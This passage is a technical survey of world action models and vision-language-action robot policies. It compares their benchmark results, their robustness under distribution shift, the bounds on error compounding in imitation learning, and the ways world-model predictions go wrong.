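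Even with a better world model, a planner can choose only among the actions its policy proposes. Zhou and colleagues simulated a damaged motor by restricting the torque at one of a walking robot's foot joints, and D-MPC's score fell from 76.2 to 22.7. They then retrained only the world model on 100 runs with the damaged joint, which raised the score to 30.7. The proposals still came from a policy trained on an intact robot. This probably partly explains why the score recovered so little, although a robot with a weak foot may be unable to walk as well as before under any controller.

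## Models that generate the action and the predicted future together

The planners of Qi and colleagues and of Hegde and colleagues use one network to propose actions and another to predict their results. A world action model (WAM) is a single network that predicts both the robot's actions and the future they lead to. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses this name rather than "video action model" because the predicted future could also consist of touch or force readings. Most current WAMs predict images.

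A vision-language-action model (VLA) doesn't have to predict what will happen next, and it is pretrained mostly on still images with text. Ye and colleagues say this explains why a VLA can move a can to a photograph of Taylor Swift but can't untie a shoelace. It learned from web data to recognise Swift and from robot data to move a can. If the robot data contain no examples of untying, the model can't learn the hand movements from captions.

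A WAM also differs from a separate world model. The world model of Qi and colleagues takes a proposed action as input, whereas a WAM takes only the observation *I* and the instruction *c*, and generates the future video *v* and the action chunk *a* together. Ye and colleagues split this joint prediction into two factors:

*p*(*v*, *a* | *I*, *c*) = *p*(*v* | *I*, *c*) · *p*(*a* | *I*, *v*)

The factor *p*(*v* | *I*, *c*) predicts what the cameras will record as the robot does the task. The factor *p*(*a* | *I*, *v*) is an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action that would turn the current scene into the predicted one. It omits the instruction, on the assumption that the instruction adds no information about the action once the future is known. For example, if the predicted video shows the block moving from 10 to 6 centimetres from the target, the inferred action is a 4-centimetre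 push.

This predicted future shows the robot acting as the demonstrators did, so, like an ordinary generated video, it doesn't help the robot compare two pushes. A WAM can compare them only if it is also trained on examples in which the action is given as input.

### One network in three roles

*Cosmos Policy* trains one network in both ways. It starts from Cosmos-Predict2, an NVIDIA video generator with 2 billion parameters, and leaves the architecture unchanged. The generator works on a sequence of latent frames, and *Cosmos Policy* inserts the robot's data into this sequence as extra frames. With three cameras, the sequence has 11 frames: a blank, the joint readings, three current images, the action chunk, the future joint readings, three future images and a value. To turn the action chunk into a frame, the program rescales its numbers to between −1 and 1 and repeats them until they fill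 the frame. The future images show only the moment when the chunk ends.

Training adds noise to some frames, and the network learns to restore them using the clean ones. The choice of clean frames determines which function the network learns.

| Role | Clean frames | Frames to generate | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Current state | Action, future state, value | 50% |
| World model | Current state, action | Future state, value | 25% |
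| Value function | Current state, action, future state | Value | 25% |

A further mask can limit which inputs the network uses to predict the value. The network learns the state value *V* if the mask hides the current state and the action, and the action value *Q* if it hides the future state.

When the network runs as a plain policy, it generates the action, the predicted future and the value together, and the software uses only the action. In this mode it succeeded in 98.5% of 6,000 trials on the LIBERO benchmark, 1.1 percentage points above the next best method. On RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated kitchen tasks, it succeeded in 67.1% of trials after training on 50 demonstrations per task, while the closest competitors reached 66.4% with 300 demonstrations per task. On a real two-armed robot, its average score over four tasks was 93.6. The paper's results define this score as the average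 percentage of each task completed, so unfinished runs also earned points, although the introduction calls it a success rate.

In the real tests, a competing VLA trained by regression often reached between two candies instead of towards either one. This looks like the averaging in the obstacle example, but the paper offers that explanation only as a hypothesis.

The pretrained video weights mattered more than the extra predictions. Training the same network from random weights lowered the LIBERO score by 3.9 points, while removing the future and value from the training targets lowered it by 1.5. When folding shirts on a real robot, the network trained from random weights scored 18.7 points lower. It moved so jerkily that the researchers stopped testing it for fear of damaging the robot.

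### Why planning needed the robot's own runs

The 12.5-point gain from planning on the two candy tasks came after the researchers had trained the network further on recorded runs, a step they considered critical.

The demonstrations on the real robot contained no failures, so the value function was trained only on states that led to success, and the world model had no examples of a zip bag's slider slipping out of the gripper. In one case, the world model trained on demonstrations failed to predict such a slip, so a planner could have given the bad grip a high score. After training on the recorded runs, the model predicted the slip. The bag task needed 143 additional runs because the arms often hide the bag from the cameras and a difference of a few millimetres can decide the outcome.

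Only 10% of this further training was for the policy role. Much of the new data came from the original network's own runs, so the copy was trained on the kind of actions it would have to evaluate. At run time, the original network proposes actions, and the retrained copy predicts and scores their results. The planner therefore has two sets of weights again, though both share one architecture. The planner takes about 5 seconds to choose 2 seconds of movement.

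### The argument from video

Ye and colleagues argue more broadly that WAMs learn from video how things move, that this knowledge transfers to choosing actions, and that it helps in settings the robot data did not cover. Their model, DreamZero, adapts a video generator with 14 billion parameters. It denoises 1.6 seconds of video and the matching action chunk together. After the robot carries out the chunk, the software replaces the predicted images in the model's memory with real ones, so errors in one predicted clip do not carry over into the next.

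The main training data were about 500 hours of recordings from a two-armed robot that people controlled in 22 places, including homes, shops and offices. The average recording lasts 4.4 minutes and contains about 42 small tasks, with little deliberate repetition.

The evidence that models learn dynamics from video is partly indirect. On easy pick-and-place tasks, the 14-billion-parameter version completed 50% of the work on average, compared with 21% for the 5-billion-parameter version. The smaller version hallucinated more, which led to wrong actions. However, the tests by Zhao and colleagues on spoiled grasps suggest that a video model can learn what movement looks like without learning whether a grip will hold.

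Ye and colleagues tested whether knowledge from video transfers to action by training DreamZero on recordings of nine new tasks without action labels. Twenty minutes of video from another robot raised average progress on those tasks from 38.3% to 55.4%, and 12 minutes of video of people raised it to 54.3%. The standard errors were between 7.6 and 10.4 points, so these gains could be due to chance.

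An experiment in simulation gives much stronger evidence. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) withheld each of LIBERO's four groups of tasks from training in turn. A WAM that generates the future at run time succeeded on 6.25% of the withheld tasks. After its video network also trained on recordings of those tasks, with no action data, it succeeded on 69.90%. Video without actions can therefore greatly improve a policy's performance on new tasks, at least when the robot and the simulator stay the same.

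Ye and colleagues tested DreamZero in places and with objects absent from its robot data. On familiar kinds of tasks, it made 62.2% progress on average, against 27.4% for the best pretrained VLA. On ten tasks that the robot data did not contain, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, the figures were 39.5% and 16.3%. "Zero-shot" in the paper's title means that the robot had no demonstrations of the task, although the internet video used for pretraining may have shown people doing it.

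These figures measure task progress rather than completion. The paper also reports success rates for unfamiliar tasks on a second robot, with 40 runs per model. DreamZero succeeded in nine runs (22.5%), and two VLAs succeeded in five (12.5%) and three (7.5%). There are too few successes to rule out chance as the cause of these differences at the usual 5% level.

WAMs' advantage over VLAs also depends on the test. LIBERO-Plus changes the cameras, lighting, backgrounds, object layout, instruction wording, sensor noise and the robot's starting position in LIBERO tasks. Zhou, Ni and colleagues report that π0.5, a VLA with extensive robot pretraining, had a success rate of 84.4% on LIBERO-Plus, higher than any WAM they tested. But π0.5 can't learn from video without actions, and it succeeded on only 9.4% of the withheld tasks.

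Running a large video generator also takes a lot of computation. DreamZero originally took 5.7 seconds to generate a chunk. Ye and colleagues reduced this to 0.15 seconds, partly by using two top-end processors and removing the noise in a single step. The robot executes one chunk while the model prepares the next. Ye and colleagues say the model still has trouble with tasks that need precision below a centimetre, such as inserting a key.

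DreamZero differs from the VLAs in its pretraining, its training targets and its use of a predicted future at run time, so the comparison can't show which of these differences helped.

### Must the robot generate the future at run time?

Generating a video before every movement is worth the delay only if the video improves the action. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by separating the effect of training on video from the effect of predicting video at run time. Its model joins a 5-billion-parameter video network to a 1-billion-parameter action network. During training, the video network learns to predict future frames and the action network learns to generate actions. An attention mask, which controls what information each part of a network can use, gives the action network access to the encoded current image but not to the future frames. The model omits those frames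 at run time.

Yuan and colleagues compared this training-only design with three variants. The table gives success rates on LIBERO and on RoboTwin, a set of more than 50 simulated two-arm tasks.

| Variant | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Future predicted in training only | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Future and action generated together | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Future generated first, then the action | 91.3% | 98.0% |
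| No video training | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Skipping future generation at run time made little difference, but removing video training lowered scores by 8 points on RoboTwin and 4 on LIBERO. When folding towels on a real robot, the variant without video training succeeded 10% of the time, far less often than the other three. The model that predicts video only during training took 0.19 seconds per chunk, compared with 0.81 for the variant that generates the future first. Yuan and colleagues conclude that video prediction may be useful mainly for what the network learns from it during training.

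The averages don't show how widely results differ between tasks. In RoboTwin's uncluttered scenes, the training-only model opened a microwave in 62% of trials, while the model that generates future and action together did so in 3%. The training-only model was worse at moving a stapler onto a pad, succeeding in 77% of trials compared with 85% for the other model.

*Forward Dynamics Models* (2026) also uses future prediction only in training, and gives the further reason that errors in a generated future can carry over into the policy's actions.

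However, in simulation, Yuan and colleagues tested their policies under conditions much like those in training. *RealtimeWAM* (2026), which measures ways of speeding up WAMs, reports that the training-only model's success rate falls from 97.6% on LIBERO to 49.8% on LIBERO-Plus. This alone doesn't show that the lack of a predicted future caused the drop, since other policies also do worse on LIBERO-Plus.

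Zhou, Ni and colleagues compared models that used the architecture and training settings of Yuan and colleagues and differed only in whether the mask let the action network read the future frames.

| Test | Future available at run time | Training only |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar LIBERO tasks | 97.75% | 96.85% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 67.72% | 53.75% |
| Only 10 demonstrations per task | 96.95% | 88.50% |
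| Withheld tasks, no data | 6.25% | 2.10% |
| Withheld tasks, video without actions | 69.90% | 5.90% |

On familiar tasks, the result agrees with that of Yuan and colleagues. The largest gap is in the last row, although both models trained on the same videos of the withheld tasks. The mask probably explains this gap. In the training-only model, the video network may learn how a new task should look, but the action network has no access to the frames the video network predicts.

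In *iWAM*, Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026) found an even larger difference after training on DROID, the varied collection of real recordings that Guo and colleagues also used. On tasks absent from training, the training-only model succeeded in 9.2% of simulated trials and 13.3% of real ones, while a model that first generated the future succeeded in 96.7% and 80.0%. When the task was to put three blocks in a bowl, the training-only model placed at least one block in 80% of trials but never all three. It sometimes handled the wrong object, or gave up on the right one after a missed grasp. *Faster-WAM* (2026) also concludes that a robot needs a representation of the future at run time when conditions change.

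*What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that letting the action network read the predicted future helps on some tasks but not others. In two matched comparisons, this raised success on LIBERO-Plus by 16 and 15 points but lowered it on a set of familiar humanoid tasks by 2 and 4 points.

Tang and colleagues also disagree with Yuan and colleagues about training. On the familiar humanoid tasks, behaviour cloning alone worked best, and every added prediction target lowered the score. But on LIBERO-Plus, video prediction raised success from 77.96% to 81.22%, mostly through better handling of moved cameras. Tang and colleagues used a different base model and different tasks from Yuan and colleagues in this experiment, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. The choice of base model may matter as much as the predicted future. The 77.96% from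 behaviour cloning alone is about 10 points above the score of the WAM with run-time prediction in the comparison by Zhou, Ni and colleagues, although differences in training make the two figures hard to compare.

For robots that will meet new conditions, the evidence favours giving the action network some information about the future. On familiar tasks, the training-only design is faster and about as good. But the studies are not fully independent, because Yuan's, Zhou's and Kapoor's groups all used the same 5-billion-parameter video generator, and Tang and colleagues used Yuan's framework to compare run-time designs. Zhou's and Kapoor's groups also propose replacements for the training-only model, so a test by a group without a competing method would be useful.

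### One pass over noise

The action network may need information about the future, but not a finished video. Zhou, Ni and colleagues took a trained WAM that normally removes noise from the future frames in ten steps and ran it with fewer steps, without retraining it. With a single step, the future frames the network receives are pure noise. Even so, this model beat the training-only one by 8 to 90 points on four tests of generalisation. The other nine steps added at most 1.8 points, and on one test they lowered the score.

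The training loss explains how noise can help. The network receives pure noise ε in place of the future *v* and has to estimate ε − *v*. Its best estimate is:

ε − E[*v* | *I*, *c*]

In the first step, the network must work out the average future E[*v* | *I*, *c*] from the current image and the instruction. Its internal values therefore already contain a rough forecast that the action network can read.

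Zhou, Ni and colleagues built Simple-WAM on this finding. It runs the video network once on pure noise, and half of its training examples have pure noise in place of the future. Simple-WAM succeeded in 79.5% of LIBERO-Plus trials, more than the model that removes all the noise. It took 75 milliseconds per chunk, compared with 287 for that model and 62 for the training-only model. When the researchers replaced the noise with zeros, success on one group of withheld tasks fell from 97.2% to 9.8%. They attribute the drop to pretraining, in which the video network learned to process noise but never received frames of zeros.

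Averaging possible futures has the same problem as averaging actions in the obstacle example. Kapoor and colleagues report that a policy trained with randomly drawn noise fits varied datasets such as DROID poorly, because the noise contains no information about which future the demonstrator chose.

Their method, iWAM, instead runs the generator backwards from each recorded future to find the noise that would produce it. In the obstacle example, right-hand demonstrations would then be paired with positive noise and left-hand ones with negative noise, so the action network could learn to infer the side from the noise. They also train the video network to turn noise into a future in one step, because a single step of an ordinary flow model may not contain enough information. At run time, iWAM draws new noise and runs the video network once. Kapoor and colleagues report success close to that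 of the model that generates the future first, with about a sixth of the delay.

Both groups may be right about their own data. Pan and colleagues found little sign of conflicting options in standard simulated benchmarks, and an average future is good enough if a task has only one sensible solution. DROID has recordings from hundreds of scenes, so the same view and instruction are more likely to have several reasonable continuations.

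### Does the action match the imagined future?

Training a network to predict an action and a future together doesn't guarantee that the action would produce that future. Suppose again that the expert always closes half the gap to the target, so a block at distance *s* moves to *s*′ = 0.5*s* after the action *a* = −0.5*s*. The network could compute the action from the predicted future as *s*′ − *s*, or ignore the future and output −0.5*s*. Both rules fit the demonstrations perfectly. If the block is 10 centimetres away and the predicted image shows it at 8, the first rule gives a push of 2 centimetres and the second a push of 5.

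More varied recordings make it easier to learn the correct rule. Ye and colleagues found that a model trained on 500 hours of varied data reached 50% task progress on easy tasks, compared with 33% for one trained on 500 hours in which operators repeated the same tasks many times. They attribute the difference to better inverse dynamics.

The DreamZero paper compares generated videos with what the robot did, and reports that the model's actions closely follow its video, even when the video shows a mistake, and that most failures begin with an error in the video. This agreement would be expected if the video guides the action, but it could also arise because the network computes both from the same image and instruction. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to change the predicted future and measure what happens to the action.

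Tang and colleagues altered the predicted future frames in two WAMs and measured how the actions changed. When they mixed noise into the frames, the actions changed by less than 1% and success hardly changed, even at the strongest setting. When they swapped the order of the two future frames, the actions changed by about 2% on familiar tasks and 13% to 14% on LIBERO-Plus, where success fell by 24 to 32 points. The predicted future therefore affects the action mainly through the order of events, and the exact content of the images seems to matter much less.

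The noise test is limited because these networks learn to work with noisy frames during training, so they may still extract the content from a corrupted image. A stronger test would replace the predicted future with a different but plausible one, such as a video of the arm reaching for the cup on the left instead of the one on the right. If the arm still reached for the cup on the right, that would show that the action does not depend on the predicted content.

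Zhou, Ni and colleagues found that one pass over noise worked about as well as generating the whole future, which also suggests that finished images matter little. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Ye and colleagues that better video leads directly to better actions. One possible explanation is that a larger video network produces both better images and more useful internal values, and the actions depend on the internal values.

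Even a clear predicted video of the gripper holding a cup is weak evidence that the chosen action will produce that grip, because the network may have computed the action without relying on the video. Giving the action to a world model as an input would be a more direct way to check it before the robot moves. Simple-WAM and iWAM generate no finished video at run time, so there is none to inspect.

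## How robot policies fail when conditions change

The policies described so far work best in conditions similar to their training data. Distribution shift can take three forms, each with its own causes and remedies.

An appearance shift changes how the scene looks but not the task, for example when someone moves the camera or switches on a lamp. Yuan and colleagues' training-only WAM succeeds in 97.6% of standard LIBERO trials. *OpenWAM* (2026), which presents an open framework for building and testing WAMs, reports that this model's success rate is 16.4% when the cameras are moved.

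In a task shift, the robot has to do a job or handle an object that was not in its training data. When Zhou and colleagues withheld groups of LIBERO tasks from training, a WAM of the same design succeeded on about 2% of the withheld tasks.

The remaining form of shift, drift, comes from the policy's own actions. Even when the room and the task are unchanged, small errors move the arm or the object into positions absent from the demonstrations. Chi and colleagues' mat-unrolling robot drifted when it missed its first grasp, and it then kept repeating the failed movement. An appearance shift can also start drift. For example, moving the camera may make the robot's first reach slightly inaccurate.

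### How drift grows with the length of a task

Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved the classic bound on drift in behaviour cloning. Suppose a task takes *T* steps and every wrong step costs 1. In the states that the expert visits, the policy chooses a wrong action with probability ε. In the worst case, the policy never finds its way back after the first wrong action, so every later step is wrong too. A first error at step 1 then costs *T*, one at step 2 costs *T* − 1, and so on. The probability that the first error comes at any given step is at most ε, so the expected cost is at most:

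ε*T* + ε(*T* − 1) + … + ε = ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2

The bound grows with the square of the task's length, T. If ε is 0.001, the bound is about 5 wrong steps in a task of 100 steps and about 20 in a task of 200. A policy that recovered immediately from every error would average only εT wrong steps, or 0.1 and 0.2 in these tasks, so most of the wrong steps that the bound allows come from failing to recover.

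In many tasks, a single bad step can ruin the result. If each of 100 steps has an independent 1% chance of causing failure, the robot succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To succeed 90% of the time, it would need a failure rate of about 0.1% per step. Real steps are not independent, however. A misleading reflection may cause ten errors in one run and none in the next, so more runs can finish without an error than the calculation suggests.

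If a robot predicts actions in chunks of eight, a 100-step task takes 13 decisions instead of 100. If each decision had a 1% chance of ruining the task, the robot would succeed 88% of the time. But predicting eight actions is harder than predicting one, and if a chunk fails eight times as often as a single action, chunking no longer helps.

Corrective data reduce the effect of each error. In DAgger, an algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, the policy controls the robot and an expert supplies the correct action for each state it reaches. The next round of training includes these states, so the policy can learn how to recover from them. If the policy errs with probability ε at each of *T* steps and needs at most *k* steps to recover, the expected number of steps affected by errors is at most about ε*Tk*, which grows in proportion to the task's length instead of its square.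 The human corrections in *π\*0.6* have a similar purpose. Unlike recording successful demonstrations, collecting these corrections requires someone to watch the robot make mistakes.

### Why continuous actions are harder to imitate

The bound depends on ε, the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's. This makes sense for discrete actions, such as chess moves. But a robot's actions are continuous, so even placing the hand 0.1 millimetres from the expert's position counts as an error. Such errors occur at nearly every step, so ε is close to 1 and the bound is useless.

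Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, analysed the size of the errors. They considered systems in which a disturbance dies away exponentially without intervention, and experts whose actions depend smoothly on the state. They proved that even this apparently easy setting includes problems in which the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator, relative to its error on the expert's data, grows exponentially with the length of the task. For example, if the policy's corrections multiply an error by 1.2 at each step, a deviation of 0.1 millimetres becomes about 4 millimetres after 20 steps and 90 centimetres after 50.

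The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's corrections stabilise its own system but destabilise the other, and the demonstrations do not contain enough information to identify which system the robot is in. A policy that did nothing would be stable in both but would not imitate the expert. A policy that imitates the expert well must make corrections, which amplify its errors in one of the two systems. Changing the learning algorithm doesn't help if the only data comes from the expert, so the result also covers offline reinforcement learning.

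Exponential error growth is a worst case, and it may not occur when a robot folds a shirt. Simchowitz and colleagues identify ways to avoid it, such as spreading the demonstrations widely enough around the expert's usual path that ordinary behaviour cloning keeps errors under control. Qi and colleagues added random movements to their world model's training data for a related reason. But if the system is unstable by itself, no method that only observes the expert can avoid the exponential growth.

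The proof also does not cover diffusion policies or action chunks, because it applies only to policies that choose each action smoothly from the current state, with at most a fixed amount of added noise. In a simulation of one of the difficult systems, the policy trained by regression strayed furthest from the expert's path. A diffusion policy did better, and executing four or eight actions at a time reduced the error further. Taking random actions or no action caused larger errors at first, but those errors did not build up. Both ended closer to the path than every learned policy.

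The result is a reason to use a diffusion policy even when only one action is correct. This fits the experiments of Pan and colleagues, in which flow matching had an advantage although they did not find several modes. But their two-step policy, which uses no randomness at run time, did about as well as flow matching, so randomness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### From near 100% to much less

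Standard LIBERO tests use scenes very similar to those in the demonstrations. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) repeats the tasks with seven kinds of change, from moved cameras to reworded instructions, and reports that success rates fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes.

In *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compiled results for many policies from their own tests and from earlier papers. The table gives success rates for four VLAs and one WAM, Cosmos Policy. Each of the last three columns covers one kind of change.

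| Policy | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | Camera | Robot's start | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 42.9% | 1.8% | 46.2% | 69.0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 53.6% | 13.8% | 6.0% | 85.0% |
| X-VLA | 98.1% | 71.4% | 23.4% | 89.7% | 88.2% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 82.2% | 75.8% | 63.3% | 96.5% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 85.7% | 75.4% | 77.5% | 96.9% |

The policies are within about 4 points of one another on LIBERO but 43 points apart on LIBERO-Plus, so the standard score is a poor measure of robustness. Even for π0.5, the best policy in the table, the failure rate more than quadruples when conditions change, from 3.1% to 14.3%.

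Newer policies have reduced the gap. The highest LIBERO-Plus score reported in *OpenWAM* is 89.0%, for the VLA Qwen-RobotManip. The paper argues that a model does well on such a test if its pretraining data resemble the test conditions. A policy pretrained on many camera positions may have learned to handle any new one, or it may already have seen views close to those in the test. In the second case, its score doesn't predict how well it would handle an unfamiliar view.

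Moved cameras and unusual starting positions cause the largest drops in performance in most of these tests. Moving the camera changes where every object appears in the image, whereas changing the lighting affects only the colours. A policy that has learned to match image positions to hand positions may therefore reach to one side of the object when the camera moves. An unusual starting position, like drift, may put the arm in a state that the demonstrations don't cover, so this part of LIBERO-Plus partly tests whether a policy can recover from unfamiliar states.

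Similarly, a WAM in *What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* (2026) succeeded in 94.3% of trials with changed lighting but 51.2% with a changed viewpoint. *RoboPlayground* (2026) trained six policies on identical demonstrations and found that all six handled some kinds of change better than others, though how much performance they lost depended on the architecture. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) traces most of the loss under visual changes to the way VLAs represent positions in space. It reports that adapting that part of existing models greatly improved results with new viewpoints, which suggests that the models still had usable object-handling skills.

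Real rooms often differ from the training data in several ways at once, so *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) tests 12 VLAs under combined changes. One combination adds noise to the robot's actions and changes its starting position. Another changes eight things, including the target object's size, the light's direction and the background. Both reference models did badly under all three combinations selected for the main comparison. Another benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, changes the objects and the environment. *ScaleVLA* (2026) uses it to test policies built on models with up to 552 billion parameters.

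### Tests on real robots

Simulated tests can change one condition at a time and run thousands of trials, but they leave out much of what can go wrong with a real robot. X-VLA scored 98.1% on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, but its average success rate was 3.3% across 18 real tasks for two-armed robots, according to RoboDojo benchmark results reported in *OpenWAM*. The real tasks are harder and use different robots, so the change of conditions explains only part of the difference. Still, a near-perfect LIBERO score does not mean that a policy is ready for general use.

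RoboArena (2025) distributes real-robot tests among several universities. Evaluators choose their own scenes and tasks, run two policies without knowing which is which, and record which did better. The project combines these comparisons into a ranking. The tests cover more variety than a single laboratory could, but any two tests differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference made a policy fail.

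*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) looks for efficient ways to test, on a physical robot, how chosen factors such as camera viewpoint affect a policy. According to the paper, earlier studies of this kind usually found policies more sensitive to changes in viewpoint and in the starting positions of the robot and objects than to changes in lighting and background. Google DeepMind's Veo study also ranks scene changes by their effect, but uses generated video.

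A 2025 Toyota Research Institute study compared large behaviour models, which are diffusion policies pretrained on many tasks, with single-task policies in blind, randomised trials. It found that this pretraining made the policies more robust. Blinding matters because the person running the test sets up the objects and often judges the outcome, and could unintentionally favour one policy if they knew which one was running.

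### Do world action models degrade less than VLAs?

Ye and colleagues argue that learning from video should make a WAM more robust than a VLA. Zhang and colleagues tested this with released models and concluded that WAMs are generally robust to noise and to changes in lighting and layout. They also built RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, which applies the seven types of change in LIBERO-Plus to a two-armed robot. The WAM LingBot-VA succeeded in 74.2% of trials on this benchmark, compared with 58.6% for the VLA π0.5.

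However, LingBot-VA was already ahead without the changes, at 92.1% to 78.4%. It lost about 18 points and π0.5 lost about 20, so most of its lead with the changes doesn't come from robustness. LingBot-VA also took 5.2 seconds to generate each chunk in this test, compared with 0.48 seconds with the settings for real robots. On LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 scored higher than both WAMs in the study. The models also had different training data. For example, π0.5 had learned from a large mixture of robot and web data, while Cosmos Policy went straight from video pretraining to the benchmark's demonstrations.

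A model's score can depend heavily on the software used to test it. When Zhang and colleagues ran π0 themselves, it scored 69.4% on LIBERO-Plus, compared with the published 53.6%. With moved cameras, it scored 61.0% instead of 13.8%. Differences this large can change which way of generating actions appears more robust. *RobustVLA* (2025) found that π0, which uses flow matching, was more robust than π0-FAST, which has the same pretrained base but generates actions one token at a time. On LIBERO-Plus, π0-FAST scored 61.6%, which is higher than π0's published score but lower than the score Zhang and colleagues measured.

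A fairer comparison leaves out models pretrained on robot data. *OpenWAM* compares two models without such pretraining, a VLA called StarVLA and Yuan and colleagues' training-only WAM. The WAM did better on familiar tasks, but on LIBERO-Plus it scored 51.5% and StarVLA scored 74.1%. *OpenWAM* attributes this gap to errors that accumulate when a model predicts a long future. That can't be the direct cause here, because this WAM doesn't generate a future at run time. The two models also have different architectures, and architecture can matter just as much among WAMs. *Faster-WAM* uses the same video generator as the training-only WAM and performs similarly on LIBERO, but it scores 78.3% on LIBERO-Plus.

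Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the best-matched evidence in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*. They trained policies with several kinds of pretrained network on the LIBERO demonstrations, without pretraining on robot data, and tested each policy once on the same 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks. Policies in the same row of the table share an architecture and training data, and differ only in their training targets. Some learned only actions, while others also learned to generate future images or to predict a compressed code of the future from the current image. The code predictor is removed after training, so it doesn't slow the robot down.

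| Pretrained network | Actions only | With future images | With future codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video generator | 45.55% | 55.31% | 64.54% |
| Image generator | 61.35% | 65.27% | 79.95% |
| Vision-language model | 77.03% | not tested | 81.14% |
| Image encoder | 68.26% | not tested | 70.39% |

Learning about the future raised the score in every row, although the image encoder's 2-point gain could be due to chance. The gains from future codes are somewhat overstated for the two generators, because the table shows only the best-scoring of the several kinds of code tested. With another kind of code, the video generator scored 55.58%, almost the same as with future images.

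The vision-language model did better with actions alone than either generator did with future images. This counts against the claim that WAMs are generally more robust, but it doesn't show that vision-language pretraining is better, because the networks also differ in architecture, as Yu and colleagues note. The best image-generator policy and the best vision-language policy are only about 1 point apart.

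A policy can also improve on average but get worse under some conditions. Future codes raised the vision-language policy's success with changed backgrounds from 54.8% to 81.7%, but lowered it from 68.0% to 61.4% when the robot started in an unusual position. The video-generator policy succeeded about a quarter of the time with cameras in new positions, whether it learned from future images or future codes. This weakness therefore probably comes from the pretrained network or how it encodes images, not from generating video.

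In another experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a policy with future codes for either 10,000 or 20,000 updates. Both versions scored 97.45% on LIBERO, but the longer training raised the LIBERO-Plus score from 48.47% to 55.58%. An engineer who looked only at the LIBERO score would have seen no benefit from the longer training.

There is no good evidence that, with matched data, WAMs as a group degrade less than VLAs. There is better evidence that learning to predict the future makes a given policy more robust. The matched comparison of WAMs by Zhou and colleagues can't be used to rank the two groups because it did not include a VLA.

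### What the failures look like

A policy may carry out a familiar task instead of the one in the instruction. *LIBERO-Plus* reports that the models tend to ignore instructions completely. Behaviour cloning naturally leads to this when each training scene is paired with only one task. If every demonstration in a certain kitchen scene puts the mug on the plate, the image is enough to predict the actions, and using the words does not improve the network's predictions. When someone then asks for the bowl, the arm may still reach for the mug.

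Tests that reword the instruction are hard to interpret because a policy that ignores language does just as well with the new wording as with the old. Researchers can detect such a policy by keeping the scene the same and asking for a different object.

Policies also repeat failed movements or carry on as if the movement had succeeded. Zhang and colleagues show π0.5 misjudging the position of a red block under changed lighting, missing the grasp and failing to recover. If a miss does not move the block and the arm returns to its earlier position, the new image is nearly the same as the one before the attempt. A policy that receives only the last one or two images then has no record of the failure, so it is likely to make the same movement again. Successful demonstrations do little to teach recovery, because they seldom show a missed grasp followed by a better one.

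When a policy fails, the robot sometimes hits objects or knocks them over. In Zhang and colleagues' examples, π0.5 hit a hammer when the images were noisy and hit a block when the table was cluttered. LingBot-VA succeeded in the same situations, but these are selected cases. WAMs can fail this way too. When Yu and colleagues had a WAM put two pots on a stove, it knocked over the second. A success rate counts these runs the same as a run in which the arm stops without touching anything, although the consequences can be very different.

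*Beyond Task Success* (2026) therefore also measures how far the target object moves towards its goal and how much the robot disturbs other objects. In simulation, the WAMs often moved the target further towards its goal and disturbed other objects less than the VLAs did. The paper calls this evidence associative because the study compares publicly released models and can't isolate the cause of the difference.

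In all these failures, the arm can move as smoothly as in a successful run. An ordinary policy outputs an action chunk for any image, even the cat picture in the test by He et al., and has no output to signal that a situation is unfamiliar.

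## How world models go wrong, and how planners exploit their errors

A world model predicts an outcome for any action chunk, and the predicted video can be sharp and smooth even when the training data contained nothing similar. The video may include a hallucination, which is an event that would not happen in the real world. Because the planner compares only predictions, a hallucination can change which action the robot carries out.

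### Four faults

Suppose the robot has to lift a cup, and one proposed action closes the gripper a few centimetres to the left of it. A correct prediction shows the gripper closing on air while the cup does not move. The table lists four ways the prediction can be wrong.

| Fault | What the predicted video shows |
|---|---|
| Physically wrong event | The cup vanishes |
| Action not followed | The arm moves to the cup instead of the commanded place |
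| Growing error | The first images are right, then the cup blurs and drifts |
| False success | The arm moves as commanded, but the cup rises with it |

The faults can overlap, since a cup that rises without contact also breaks the laws of physics. False success does the most harm in a planner because the evaluator gives it a high score. A vanished cup is just as unrealistic, but it will probably get a low score, so the planner is unlikely to choose the action that led to it.

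*WFM-Eval* (Khose, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides errors about objects into four types: an object appears from nowhere, disappears, drifts away from its true path, or jumps to a new place. Some errors arise before the model predicts anything. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes an encoder that receives an image of an unfamiliar maze. The decoded image has the player and the goal in the right places, but the walls come from a maze in the training data, so every later prediction starts from the wrong walls.

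Training a model on its own output reduces the errors that build up over a prediction but doesn't remove them. With this method, Bardhan and colleagues lowered the perceptual difference from the real video by 14% on fixed cameras. Another remedy is keeping the first real image among the inputs throughout the prediction. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues tested this on one group of LIBERO tasks in *WoVR* (2026). Keeping the image lowered the perceptual difference from 0.064 to 0.051 for predictions of 128 frames, and from 0.133 to 0.091 for 512 frames.

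### Does the predicted arm follow the command?

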